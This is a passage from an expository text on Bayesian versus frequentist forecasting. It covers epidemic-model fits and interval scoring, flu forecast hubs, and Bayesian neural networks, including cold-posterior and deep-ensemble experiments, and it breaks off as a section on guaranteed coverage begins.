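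Very different parameters can produce the same early curve. When S is close to N, E and I both grow at a constant rate r, and the middle two equations reduce to (r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ. In one simulated epidemic the true values were β = 0.5, γ = 0.25 and κ = 1, which makes r about 0.175, so cases double every four days. From the first 50 days, least squares estimated β = 20.5, γ = 8.3 and κ = 0.12. These values would mean that people stop being infectious after three hours, but they give a growth rate of about 0.17. The least-squares forecast for the next ten days was off by 27 cases a day on average, compared with 69 for the uniform priors and 59 for the normal priors. Over the next 30 days, which include the peak, all three forecasts were off by more than 300.

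### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters usually publish a median and a set of intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the log score needs a full probability distribution, and they recommend the weighted interval score instead. It starts by grading each interval. If an interval from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, then:

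interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, if the outcome is outside)

A narrow interval scores well unless the observed value falls outside it, and the penalty for a miss is larger at higher confidence levels. The weighted interval score multiplies each interval score by α/2, adds the results to half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by K + 1/2, where K is the number of intervals. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the units of the data, such as cases.

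Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 cases, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 160, and 130 cases occur. The median is off by 30, so it contributes 30/2 = 15. The 50% interval is 40 wide and misses the outcome by 10, so it scores 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 and contributes 80 × 0.25 = 20. The 95% interval contains the outcome, so it scores its width of 110 and contributes 110 × 0.025 = 2.75. The total is 37.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives 15.1.

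| Forecast | Score if 105 cases occur | Score if 130 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| Median 100, 50% interval 80–120, 95% interval 50–160 | 6.1 | 15.1 |
| Median 100, 50% interval 95–105, 95% interval 85–115 | 2.3 | 23.3 |
| Exactly 100, with no interval | 5 | 30 |

The weighted interval score is proper, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast has no spread. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in the field. The usual version has 11 intervals, with coverage from 10% to 98%, according to the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022).

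### Six epidemics

Karami and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population of 100,000, one with a reproduction number of 2 and the other with 1.5, and added noise with a standard deviation of 5 cases a day. They also used four real outbreaks:

- the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco
- the same pandemic in Cumberland, Maryland, a town of about 10,000 people
- the Bombay plague of 1896–97, counted in deaths per fortnight
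- the first wave of COVID-19 in Switzerland

The plague model tracked deaths, and the COVID-19 model had a separate group for unreported infections. For each outbreak, the models were fitted to the data before each of several cutoff points and scored on their forecasts of what came next. The table shows the weighted interval scores for some of these forecasts.

| Epidemic and data used | Forecast period | Uniform priors | Normal priors | Least squares |
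|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, reproduction number 2, first 50 days | 10 days | 37.5 | 32.2 | 19.4 |
| Same epidemic, 70 days (just after the peak) | 10 days | 4.3 | 3.9 | 166.4 |
| Simulated, reproduction number 1.5, 100 days (at the peak) | 10 days | 10.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| San Francisco, 20 days | 10 days | 331 | 317 | 375 |
| San Francisco, 30 days (just before the peak) | 10 days | 1,050 | 1,046 | 3,165 |
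| Cumberland, 60 days (after the peak) | 30 days | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Bombay, 12 fortnights | 2 fortnights | 53.4 | 44.5 | 64.7 |
| Bombay, 20 fortnights (just after the peak) | 2 fortnights | 60.4 | 62.1 | 189.2 |
| Bombay, 28 fortnights | 2 fortnights | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 |

Neither method was better in every run. Some of the published results are accidental copies. The ten-day figures for Cumberland are identical to the 30-day ones and include coverage of 96.67%, which is 29 out of 30 and impossible with ten outcomes. The four-fortnight and six-fortnight figures for Bombay are also identical. In the 69 runs left after removing the copies, Bayesian forecasts with uniform priors scored better than least squares in 36 and worse in 33, while those with normal priors scored better in 38.

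Karami and colleagues conclude that Bayesian fits, especially with uniform priors, predict better early in an epidemic, and that least squares does well after the peak in real outbreaks. The claim about real outbreaks is well supported, since least squares had the lowest (best) score of the three methods in all 11 runs made well after the peaks in Cumberland and Bombay. In the simulations, however, the uniform priors did better than least squares in 10 of the 12 runs made after the peak.

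The claim about early forecasts depends on what counts as early. Karami and colleagues list the best method for each outbreak, phase and forecast length. In the earliest phase, least squares is best in five of the ten entries. The Bayesian advantage appears just before the peak, where a Bayesian fit is best in eight of the ten entries and ties for best in the other two. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian side, because the Bayesian fits were run with two sets of priors. Advice to use a Bayesian fit just before the peak is also hard to follow during an epidemic, since nobody can be sure that a peak is near until it has passed.

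### Two explanations for the same curve

The large gaps in the table mostly come from cases where the data allowed two very different explanations. In San Francisco, daily cases were still rising steeply on day 25. Either the city reported only about 1% of infections, so most people had already caught the virus and the epidemic was about to end, or it reported most infections and many people could still be infected. The normal priors and least squares both gave a reporting share of 1%, while the uniform priors gave 74% and forecast a much larger epidemic. The scores for the next 30 days were 635 for the normal priors, 694 for least squares and 5,988 for the uniform priors. With five more days of data, both Bayesian fits gave a reporting share of 3% and least squares gave 100%. Least squares then scored far worse, at 6,058 against about 455 for the Bayesian fits.

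This reversal has little to do with statistical philosophy. As with the coin, a uniform prior puts the peak of the posterior at the frequentist estimate, so the two methods should agree on the best fit if they search the same range. Karami and colleagues gave them the same ranges, so when the two fits are far apart, one of the programs has probably missed the better solution. On day 25 it was probably the Bayesian sampler, because its 95% interval for the reporting share ran from 34% to 99% even though the uniform priors allowed the 1% explanation.

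Least squares had the same trouble in the simulated epidemic with a reproduction number of 2. From 90 days of data it estimated β at 10.09, when the true value was 0.5 and the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior was 0.46. Karami and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that the least-squares search got stuck. The other, that the prior kept the Bayesian estimates realistic, can't explain the uniform-prior result, because that prior allowed β to be anything up to 25, just as the least-squares search did. The scores correctly show that this software forecast badly, but the cause was a failed search, which a frequentist could fix by starting from the Bayesian estimate.

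A prior can matter more when even unlimited data would not separate two explanations. Mohammed, Karami and Chowell (2025), in *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models*, show this with an epidemic model that includes unreported infections. Reported cases depend on the reporting share ρ multiplied by the number of exposed people E, so halving ρ and doubling E leaves the forecast of today's cases unchanged. The data can't identify ρ unless the analyst knows how many people were in each group at the start. They found that Bayesian fits of this model did better than least squares on Spain's first COVID-19 wave. Least squares did well when the data covered everything the model tracked, as with yearly counts of both lynx and hares.

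### Forecasting no epidemic

The Swiss data show a weakness of scoring forecasts in raw case counts. No cases appeared for the first 22 days. From 30 days of data, both Bayesian fits estimated a reporting share of almost zero and forecast almost no cases, while least squares forecast an epidemic. Over the next ten days, least squares scored 18 and the Bayesian fits scored 67. The 95% intervals from least squares contained every outcome, and those from the Bayesian fits contained none.

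Over 30 days the ranking reversed. The Bayesian fits scored 567 and least squares 3,952, although the least-squares intervals still contained 90% of the outcomes and the Bayesian intervals contained none. These scores favor low forecasts, because a forecast of zero is wrong only by the number of cases that occur, while a forecast of exponential growth can be too high by any amount. The San Francisco scores have the same bias, and the winning forecasts there predicted an early, low peak and missed most of what followed. Scoring the logarithms of the counts would treat forecasts of half and double the true number as equally bad, which may better reflect the consequences for a hospital deciding whether to prepare at all.

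### Priors that know the answer

In the simulations, Karami and colleagues centred the normal priors on the true parameter values, which no real forecaster would know. This hardly mattered because the priors were so wide. Each had a standard deviation of 10, while the true β was 0.5 or less. When the true value is 0.5, the prior density at β = 5 is still about 90% of its peak. If the centring had helped much, the normal priors should have beaten the uniform ones easily, but they scored better in only 12 of the 20 simulated runs.

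A forecaster with narrow priors centred on the true values would win a comparison from the first day. *BayesianFitForecast* (Karami, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024), the guide to the Bayesian software, demonstrates such priors, with standard deviations of 0.01, to illustrate strong beliefs rather than to compare forecasts. In the coin example, a forecaster who has been told that the true chance of heads is 0.3 can add 30 imaginary heads and 70 imaginary tails to the record. After three heads in three tosses, this forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.32, while Laplace's formula gives 0.8.

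Critics can't detect this kind of cheating from the scores, because the forecasts really are good, and a doctor with honest knowledge of the disease might issue the same ones. But the scores don't show how the method would do in the next epidemic, when nobody will know the right values in advance. To find out, a critic has to ask where the prior came from, or rerun the test with priors centred on the wrong values.

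The forecasts of real outbreaks have a milder version of this problem. Karami and colleagues chose their priors for San Francisco using published reproduction numbers of 2 to 3 for the 1918 pandemic there, and their priors for Bombay using an earlier estimate of 1.09. Researchers calculated these estimates after the outbreaks had ended, so a forecaster working during the outbreaks could not have used them. The outcomes were therefore not strictly held out, just as they were not when Martin tuned a baseball method on the season it was supposed to predict. The effect is probably small, because the priors were still fairly wide and the normal ones were centred in the middle of the range that least squares searched.

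### What the intervals contain

A 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's cases has to allow for uncertainty about the curve and for the random scatter of daily counts around it. Karami and colleagues describe their bootstrap intervals as percentiles of the refitted curves, which would leave out the scatter. In the earlier bell-curve example, this would mean using a variance of 1/n instead of 1 + 1/n. The guide to the Bayesian software describes its intervals the same way, so the flaw, if real, would affect both methods. However, Chowell, Bleichrodt and Luo, who wrote the least-squares software, say in *Parameter estimation and forecasting with quantified uncertainty for ordinary differential equation models* (2024) that it builds intervals "with the assumed error structure", which suggests that it does include the scatter.

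The coverage scores indicate that the forecast intervals include the scatter of the case counts as well as the uncertainty in the curve. In the simulated epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.5, the scatter had a standard deviation of 5 cases. After 120 days of data, the curve should be known much more precisely than that. If its standard error were 1 case, 95% intervals based on the curve alone would contain only about 30% of the outcomes, and with a standard error of 2 cases they would contain about 53%. The actual 95% intervals for the next 30 days contained 87% of the outcomes with the uniform priors and 90% with least squares.

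The interval scores also suggest that both programs included the scatter in their forecasts. The weighted interval score would be close to the mean absolute error if the intervals were very narrow, and about 63% of it for a well-calibrated normal forecast scored on the usual 11 intervals. The ratio was 63% (3.39/5.42) for the uniform priors and 62% (2.92/4.73) for least squares. The published description almost certainly left out this step.

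In another mistake, Karami and colleagues gave Switzerland a population of 47,332,614, more than five times the real figure. Comparing the two methods' scores can't reveal this error because both methods used the same number. A larger population takes longer to run out of susceptible people, which may help explain why most of the Swiss forecasts were too high. The model also assumed a constant transmission rate, so it couldn't represent the lockdown of March 2020.

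### Forecast hubs

Public health agencies can combine forecasts made by different methods. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the FluSight challenge since the 2013–14 influenza season. Research teams submit forecasts every week, and a hub scores and combines them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. CDC has since coordinated similar ensembles for COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV. Teams submit the median and the ends of the prediction intervals in a common format, so the hub can process forecasts regardless of how they were calculated. For each of these numbers, the FluSight ensemble takes the median across models, so a single forecast of runaway growth has little influence.

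Teams sometimes skip a week or a state, so the hubs compare models in pairs and average the ratios of their scores. They report the result relative to a simple baseline that carries the latest count forward, so a score below 1 means that a model beat the baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in accuracy in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

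*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) analysed ten seasons of forecasts, the latest being 2024–25, and sorted the models into statistical, mechanistic (such as SEIR), machine-learning and hybrid types. No type was consistently best. Up to 2020, the target was the number of people visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms, and statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. There was no consistent difference once the target became hospital admissions. The FluSight ensemble was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to forecast better.

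The analysis did not sort the models into Bayesian and frequentist ones, and many would be hard to classify. CDC (2026) charted influenza forecasts from 36 models in February 2026. One used ARIMA, a classical time-series method that frequentists usually fit by maximum likelihood. CDC's own model used PyRenew, a package for Bayesian epidemic models. Several others were already ensembles.

Pooling works best when the models make different mistakes. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that hubs should value independence as well as accuracy, because errors that models share do not cancel. If two models each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 9.5. Replacing one of them with a less accurate model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 12 but are independent of the other's, lowers this to 7.8.

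Combining the three fits in Karami and colleagues' study would often help little, because they tend to make similar errors. After 18 fortnights of the Bombay plague, just before the peak, their forecasts for the next two fortnights were off by 354 deaths with uniform priors, 351 with normal priors and 366 with least squares, and none of their 95% intervals contained either outcome. All three fits used the same model and data, so a forecasting hub would have gained more from adding a different model than from fitting this one another way.

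## Neural networks trained the Bayesian way and the ordinary way

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a forecast through layers of simple calculations. Its parameters, called weights, control how strongly each number in one layer affects the numbers in the next. An epidemic model has a few parameters with clear meanings, so a Bayesian can look to earlier outbreaks for a prior. A neural network can have hundreds of thousands of weights, and nobody has prior beliefs about any single one.

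Ordinary training looks for a single good set of weights w. It starts from random values and adjusts them over and over, using a small batch of examples each time, to make this quantity small:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + penalty(w)

Ordinary training optimizes the network's average log score on the n training examples, together with a penalty on the weights. The penalty usually grows with the squares of the weights and, as in ridge regression, corresponds to a bell-curve prior. Ordinary training therefore gives roughly a plug-in forecast from the peak of the posterior.

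Bayesian training draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages their forecasts. This average has no known formula, so careful Bayesians approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move through the possible weights and spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Networks trained this way won a contest in 2003 but did worse than ordinarily trained networks in an experiment published in 2020.

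### The 2003 feature selection challenge

In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe a contest that attracted 78 research groups. For each of five datasets, entrants had to make yes-or-no classifications from a large number of features, many of which were "probes", decoys that the organisers had generated at random.

| Dataset | Source | Features | Probes | Training cases | Test cases |
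|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 700 |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% | 300 | 2,000 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 | 800 |
| Gisette | Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 30% | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% | 2,000 | 1,800 |

The organisers hid the identity of the datasets, so nobody could build expert knowledge into a prior. They also withheld the test labels, but for 12 weeks groups could submit forecasts for a separate validation set and see their scores immediately. The main measure was the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two classes. If only 10% of compounds are active, calling every compound inactive gives an ordinary error rate of 10% but a balanced error rate of 50%. To rank the entries, the organisers compared them in pairs on each dataset, gave a point for each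 statistically significant win, and broke ties in favour of entries that used fewer features.

Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won. The table shows their result in the first round and some of the entries they beat.

| Entry | Method | Balanced error | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and Zhang | Bayesian networks and Dirichlet diffusion trees | 6.84% | 80.3% |
| Neal | Bayesian networks, small feature set | 8.20% | 4.7% |
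| Neal | Bayesian networks, large feature set | 8.21% | 60.3% |
| Torkkola and Tuv | Kernel classifiers, features chosen by random forests | 9.07% | 22.5% |
| Wu and Li | Support vector machines | 9.21% | 29.5% |
| Saffari | Committee of ordinary neural networks | 10.03% | 7.7% |

When the first round closed, the organisers released the validation labels, and groups had a week to train on those cases too and submit new forecasts. Neal and Zhang's error fell to 6.48%, and the most accurate rival's was 7.78%.

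### What the winners did

Neal and Zhang first cut the features down to a few hundred at most, using two non-Bayesian methods. One was a significance test of whether each feature, taken separately, differed between the two classes by more than chance would explain. The other was principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations that keep most of the variation in the data.

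The reduced features then went into a Bayesian neural network with a prior called automatic relevance determination (ARD). In ridge regression every weight has the same prior variance τ². ARD gives each feature its own variance, inferred from the data. If a feature doesn't help, its variance becomes small and its weights shrink almost to zero. In the earlier ridge example, a prior variance of 1 gave a weight of 2. A variance of 0.1 would give 0.5, and 0.01 would give about 0.06.

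A frequentist could also give each feature its own penalty, but would struggle to choose the penalties by cross-validation, because ten candidate values for each of 200 features give 10²⁰⁰ combinations to try. MacKay lists it as an advantage of the Bayesian approach that it can set many such control parameters at once without reserving any data for validation. In his 1996 book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal argues more broadly that Bayesian methods let people use complex networks on limited data without the overfitting that ordinary training can cause.

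Neal had also invented Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian method that arranges cases in a family tree, with similar cases on nearby branches. Neal and Zhang classified each test case from the labels of its closest relatives in the tree. This last step is the nearest-neighbour method, which has no prior. They built the trees from all the available inputs, including those of the unlabelled validation and test cases. The rules allowed this, but according to Guyon and colleagues only one other group did so.

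Several parts of this system could explain its win. The trees seem to have helped, since Neal's entries without them had errors about 1.4 points higher. The extra unlabelled data may have helped too, and a frequentist could have used them just as well. Comparing Neal's networks with Saffari's committee doesn't isolate the Bayesian contribution. Both averaged the forecasts of several networks, but the two entrants also chose their features differently, and we can't tell how much of the gap between 8.20% and 10.03% came from that.

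Skill may have mattered as well. Guyon and colleagues noticed that groups using the same kind of classifier got significantly different results, and suspected that the choice of settings was an important reason. In the foreword to *Feature Extraction* (2006), the book about the challenge, the computer scientist Peter Norvig joked that fans of Neal and Zhang were looking for proof that the win was not a fluke, and judged the matter far from settled.

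### Bagged and boosted rivals

Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman looked for the cause in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They left out the diffusion trees and gave the Bayesian networks and four non-Bayesian methods the same features:

- Bagged neural networks refit a network to many bootstrap samples of the training data and average the forecasts.
- Boosted neural networks add up many networks, each of which concentrates on the errors the earlier ones left.
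- Random forests average many decision trees, each grown on a bootstrap sample with a random choice of features at every split.
- Boosted trees apply boosting to small decision trees.

They ran the comparison twice, once with the features that passed the significance tests and once with the smaller set selected using ARD. The table shows each method's average rank for test error over the five datasets. A rank of 1 is best, and five equally good methods would each average 3.

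| Method | Average rank, screened features | Average rank, features chosen by ARD |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Random forests | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Boosted trees | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Bagged neural networks | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Boosted neural networks | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The Bayesian networks came out best both times, so the screening, the trees and the unlabelled data cannot fully explain their win. Bagging, the closest frequentist counterpart to Bayesian averaging, perturbs the data and refits the weights, while Bayesian averaging keeps the data fixed and varies the weights. Bagged networks did much worse, which suggests that averaging many networks is not enough unless they are the right ones.

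Boosted networks rose from last place to a close second once they used the features that ARD had chosen. Feature selection therefore seems to explain much of the Bayesian method's advantage over boosting, and other methods can use the chosen features. However, ranks exaggerate small differences, and on some datasets the differences in error could have been due to chance. The Bayesian networks also took several hours to run on a typical dataset, while the other methods took minutes.

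Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman doubted that many people would believe the prior of such a complex model was correct. They thought the approach succeeded because neural networks suit these problems well and MCMC is an efficient way to find many good networks and average them.

### Turning down the temperature

If the Bayesian average works because it collects good networks, and not because its posterior is correct, then some other way of weighting the networks might work better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this by varying the temperature T of the posterior:

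p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior from Bayes' theorem. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold. It concentrates more on the best-fitting weights, as if each training example had occurred 1/T times and the prior were also stronger. As T approaches 0, the posterior shrinks to its peak and the forecast becomes a plug-in forecast.

For the coin that landed heads three times out of three, a uniform prior gives a posterior proportional to θ³ at T = 1, and the forecast probability of heads is 0.8. At T = 0.5 the posterior is proportional to θ⁶, as if there had been six heads, and the forecast is 0.875. At T = 0.1 it is 0.969, and as T approaches 0 it approaches 1, the maximum likelihood forecast.

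Someone who accepts the model and the prior has no reason to cool the posterior, because the posterior predictive has the best expected log score. If a cold posterior reliably predicts better, something must be wrong with the model, the prior or the computation.

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They trained on 50,000 photographs and tested on 10,000. Ordinary training classified 92.22% of the test photographs correctly. The Bayesian average at temperature T = 1 did clearly worse than ordinary training. Below T = 0.1 its accuracy and log score improved a great deal, and even at T = 0.0001 it beat both the T = 1 average and the single ordinarily trained network. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01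 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier studies in which other researchers cooled the posterior while sampling. In one, a programming mistake caused the cooling, and in another, the original code cooled the posterior unintentionally.

### Looking for the fault

Wenzel and colleagues considered three possible causes: the computation, the prior and the likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each set of weights.

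To check the computation, they drew artificial data from the prior itself, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler predicted best at T = 1 on these data and agreed closely with a slower, more exact sampler. However, the networks in this test had only ten units in each layer. On the real photographs, a cold posterior was best for every batch size they tried.

The prior was a bell curve with variance 1 for every weight. A typical network drawn at random from it put nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes, which a sensible classifier would not do. Making the prior wider or narrower did not help, as a cold posterior still predicted better every time. Its advantage also grew as the networks got deeper and wider. The researchers concluded that the prior was probably involved but might not be the only cause.

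The likelihood seemed a less probable cause of the cold posterior effect, because ordinary training uses the same one successfully. But standard practice adds techniques that don't fit exactly into a probability model. The most important is data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts each photograph during training so that the network sees many versions of it. Wenzel and colleagues ran an experiment without such techniques and still found the effect, though they called the result "slightly inconclusive".

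### A more exact sampler

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues returned to the question with far more computing power. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a set of weights as the position of a particle and simulates its motion over a surface defined by the posterior. After each simulated path, the method accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation. Wenzel and colleagues had used a sampler that needs less computation, skips this correction and estimates the surface's slope from small batches of data.

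Producing one set of weights took about an hour on 512 specialised processors. The whole CIFAR-10 experiment needed the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training photographs, compared with 500 for ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues wanted to know how a nearly exact Bayesian would predict, and did not propose the method for practical use.

They trained every method on the same 40,960 photographs, without data augmentation. At T = 1, the Bayesian average classified 89.64% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 83.44% for ordinary training, and had a better log score. On the film reviews, T = 1 had the best accuracy and log score of all the temperatures they tried.

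They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10, with and without augmentation, and with two kinds of normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. The log loss in the table is the average log score. A forecaster who gave every class a probability of 10% would get 2.303.

| Training set-up | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
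| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Augmentation, filter response normalisation | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No augmentation, filter response normalisation | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training data included altered photographs and hurt when it did not, whichever normalisation the network used. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that adding altered photographs, or augmentation, in effect gives the model more data, so the posterior should be narrower than the standard formula makes it. If five versions of each photograph counted as five separate examples, the right temperature would be 1/5. One of the earlier studies on Wenzel and colleagues' list had used that temperature for this reason.

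Augmentation can't explain the results on film reviews, where the model already had a clean likelihood. The computation is a more likely cause there. Wenzel and colleagues reported about 81% accuracy and a log loss of 0.45 at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% and 0.35. With their own sampler and a Gaussian prior, they got 86.6% and 0.311.

The comparison with ordinary training also depends on augmentation. The Bayesian method did better when neither method could use augmentation, but ordinary training benefits greatly from it. Wenzel and colleagues' baseline reached 92.22% accuracy, compared with 89.64% for the nearly exact Bayesian average. The two figures come from slightly different networks and amounts of data, so the gap is only a rough guide. But a person who only wanted to classify photographs would probably have done better with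 ordinary training and its usual techniques than with the most computationally intensive Bayesian forecast ever made for that dataset.

### Deep ensembles

A simpler way to average networks is to train the same one several times from different random starting points and average the forecasts. This is a deep ensemble. It needs no posterior, and many researchers regard it as the main non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian networks. Izmailov and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 networks with their sampler and with some cheaper Bayesian methods:

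- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to the steps of ordinary training so that the weights keep moving around the posterior.
- Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight and adjusts the curves to fit as well as possible.

The agreement column in the table shows how often each method's top choice for a test photograph matched the nearly exact sampler's. For the sampler, it shows how well one independent run matched the other two.

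| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with the sampler | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 75.40% |
| Ordinary training | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |

The deep ensemble gained five points over a single network and came within about one point of the nearly exact Bayesian average, using less than a thousandth of the computing. Its forecasts were also closer to those of the exact posterior than the forecasts from mean-field variational inference were, although only the latter method is called Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging better than some methods that researchers accept as Bayesian.

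Averaging helps because the individual networks are often overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues found test photographs for which some of their sampled networks gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. If seven out of ten networks give "cat" a probability near 1 and the other three give "dog" a probability near 1, the average gives "cat" about 70%. Any one of these networks would have a very large log loss when it was wrong, but the average would not.

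The last column in the table gives results on test photographs to which other researchers had added blur, noise and other damage at various strengths. The most exact Bayesian method was the least accurate of the five, almost eight points behind SGLD, which had tied with it on clean photographs. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this happens because each network the exact sampler visits fits the training data less well than a network from ordinary training, and averaging makes up for this on clean photographs but not on noisy ones. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 closed the gap with ordinary training. These results suggest that good performance on damaged photographs, which researchers had often taken as evidence for Bayesian methods, may be a sign of a poor approximation to the posterior.

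### Priors, approximations and temperatures in 2026

Few people can afford 512 processors, so it matters in practice how approximations that need less computation behave. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven of them with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They tested temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, and left out data augmentation to keep it from confounding the results.

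Of the seven approximations, two were versions of mean-field variational inference. One was a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the best-fitting weights, much like the one in the heart-attack study. The other four were particle methods, which train a group of networks together while pushing either their weights or their forecasts apart. These methods are closely related to deep ensembles, which train the networks without pushing them apart.

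Each approximation ran with up to four priors: the usual normal distribution and the Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t distributions, which give large weights more probability. The choice of prior made little difference to accuracy, log loss, Brier score or calibration. For a given approximation, the curves of performance against temperature mostly overlapped.

The choice of approximation mattered much more. The mean-field methods improved a lot at lower temperatures, but even at their best temperatures they were the weakest of the seven. The Laplace approximation did well on log loss but badly on calibration. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training on every measure, and temperature affected them much less, especially when the force acted on the weights. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the approximation first, then tuning the temperature, and only then trying simple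 priors.

These tests used no augmentation, so the cold posterior effect in the mean-field methods must have another source. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work led by Odgers showing that these methods can overestimate the uncertainty of the forecasts even while they underestimate the uncertainty of the weights. For example, suppose a forecast depends on the sum of two weights, each with a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9 between them. The errors in the weights mostly cancel, so the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The best-fitting pair of independent bell curves gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is far too small. But because the curves are independent, their errors don't cancel, and the variance of the sum is 0.38, almost twice what it should be. Cooling this approximation to T = 0.53 would bring the variance of the sum back to 0.2, but it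 would shrink the weights' variances even further below their true value of 1.

The finding about priors is limited because Cheng and colleagues tested only simple priors with fixed settings and tuned each method for accuracy, which may have hurt its log loss or calibration. Fortuin and others had earlier found, using a sampler that approximates the posterior more closely, that heavy-tailed priors could improve the forecasts and weaken the cold posterior effect. In the same study, the prior made little difference under mean-field variational inference, so a crude approximation may hide the prior's influence.

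Augmentation doesn't fully explain the effect either. Cheng and colleagues cite Nabarro and others, who built augmentation into the model in a way consistent with Bayes' theorem and still found the effect.

### Which part deserves the credit

The parts of a system interact, so a prior or a temperature doesn't add a fixed amount to the system's score. In the reruns with batch normalisation, cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy by 3.7 points with augmentation and lowered it by 1.7 points without it. A heavy-tailed prior may help under one approximation and do nothing under another. So even a perfectly measured score for a whole system doesn't show whether the prior, the likelihood or the approximation produced it.

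The researchers who found causes did so by examining or changing the systems' internals. Much of their evidence was still forecast scores, but the scores came from pairs of systems that differed in one part, which only someone with access to the internals can make. Other evidence used no test labels. Wenzel and colleagues looked at networks drawn from the prior before any training. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether independent runs of their sampler gave the same forecasts. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the runs differed little more from one another than each run varied within itself. That is evidence that the sampler had found the posterior, but it doesn't show whether the posterior predicts well.

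Someone who needs to classify more photographs of the same kind can ignore the cause and use whatever scores best. The cause matters more to people who want to improve a system or use it in new conditions. In 2020 it was reasonable to respond to the cold posterior results by looking for better priors, as Wenzel and colleagues recommended. Later experiments suggest that changing the treatment of augmentation, or the approximation, would often have been a better use of the time. A user who compared the nearly exact sampler with SGLD on clean photographs would have seen scores of 89.64% and 89.32%, and had no reason to expect that one of them would fail much more often on photographs taken with a dirty lens.

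## Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage

Good scores on clean photographs did not guarantee good scores with a dirty lens. Scores measure how well a predictor forecast past outcomes, but some users need an assurance about future ones. For example, a clinic might want to give each new patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and to know before treating anyone that 90% of these intervals will contain the result. It would be encouraging if 90 of the last 100 intervals had done so, but a method with a true rate of only 85% would still do at least that well about one time in ten.

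### What a Bayesian can promise

A Bayesian already seems to have an assurance of coverage. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, is certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

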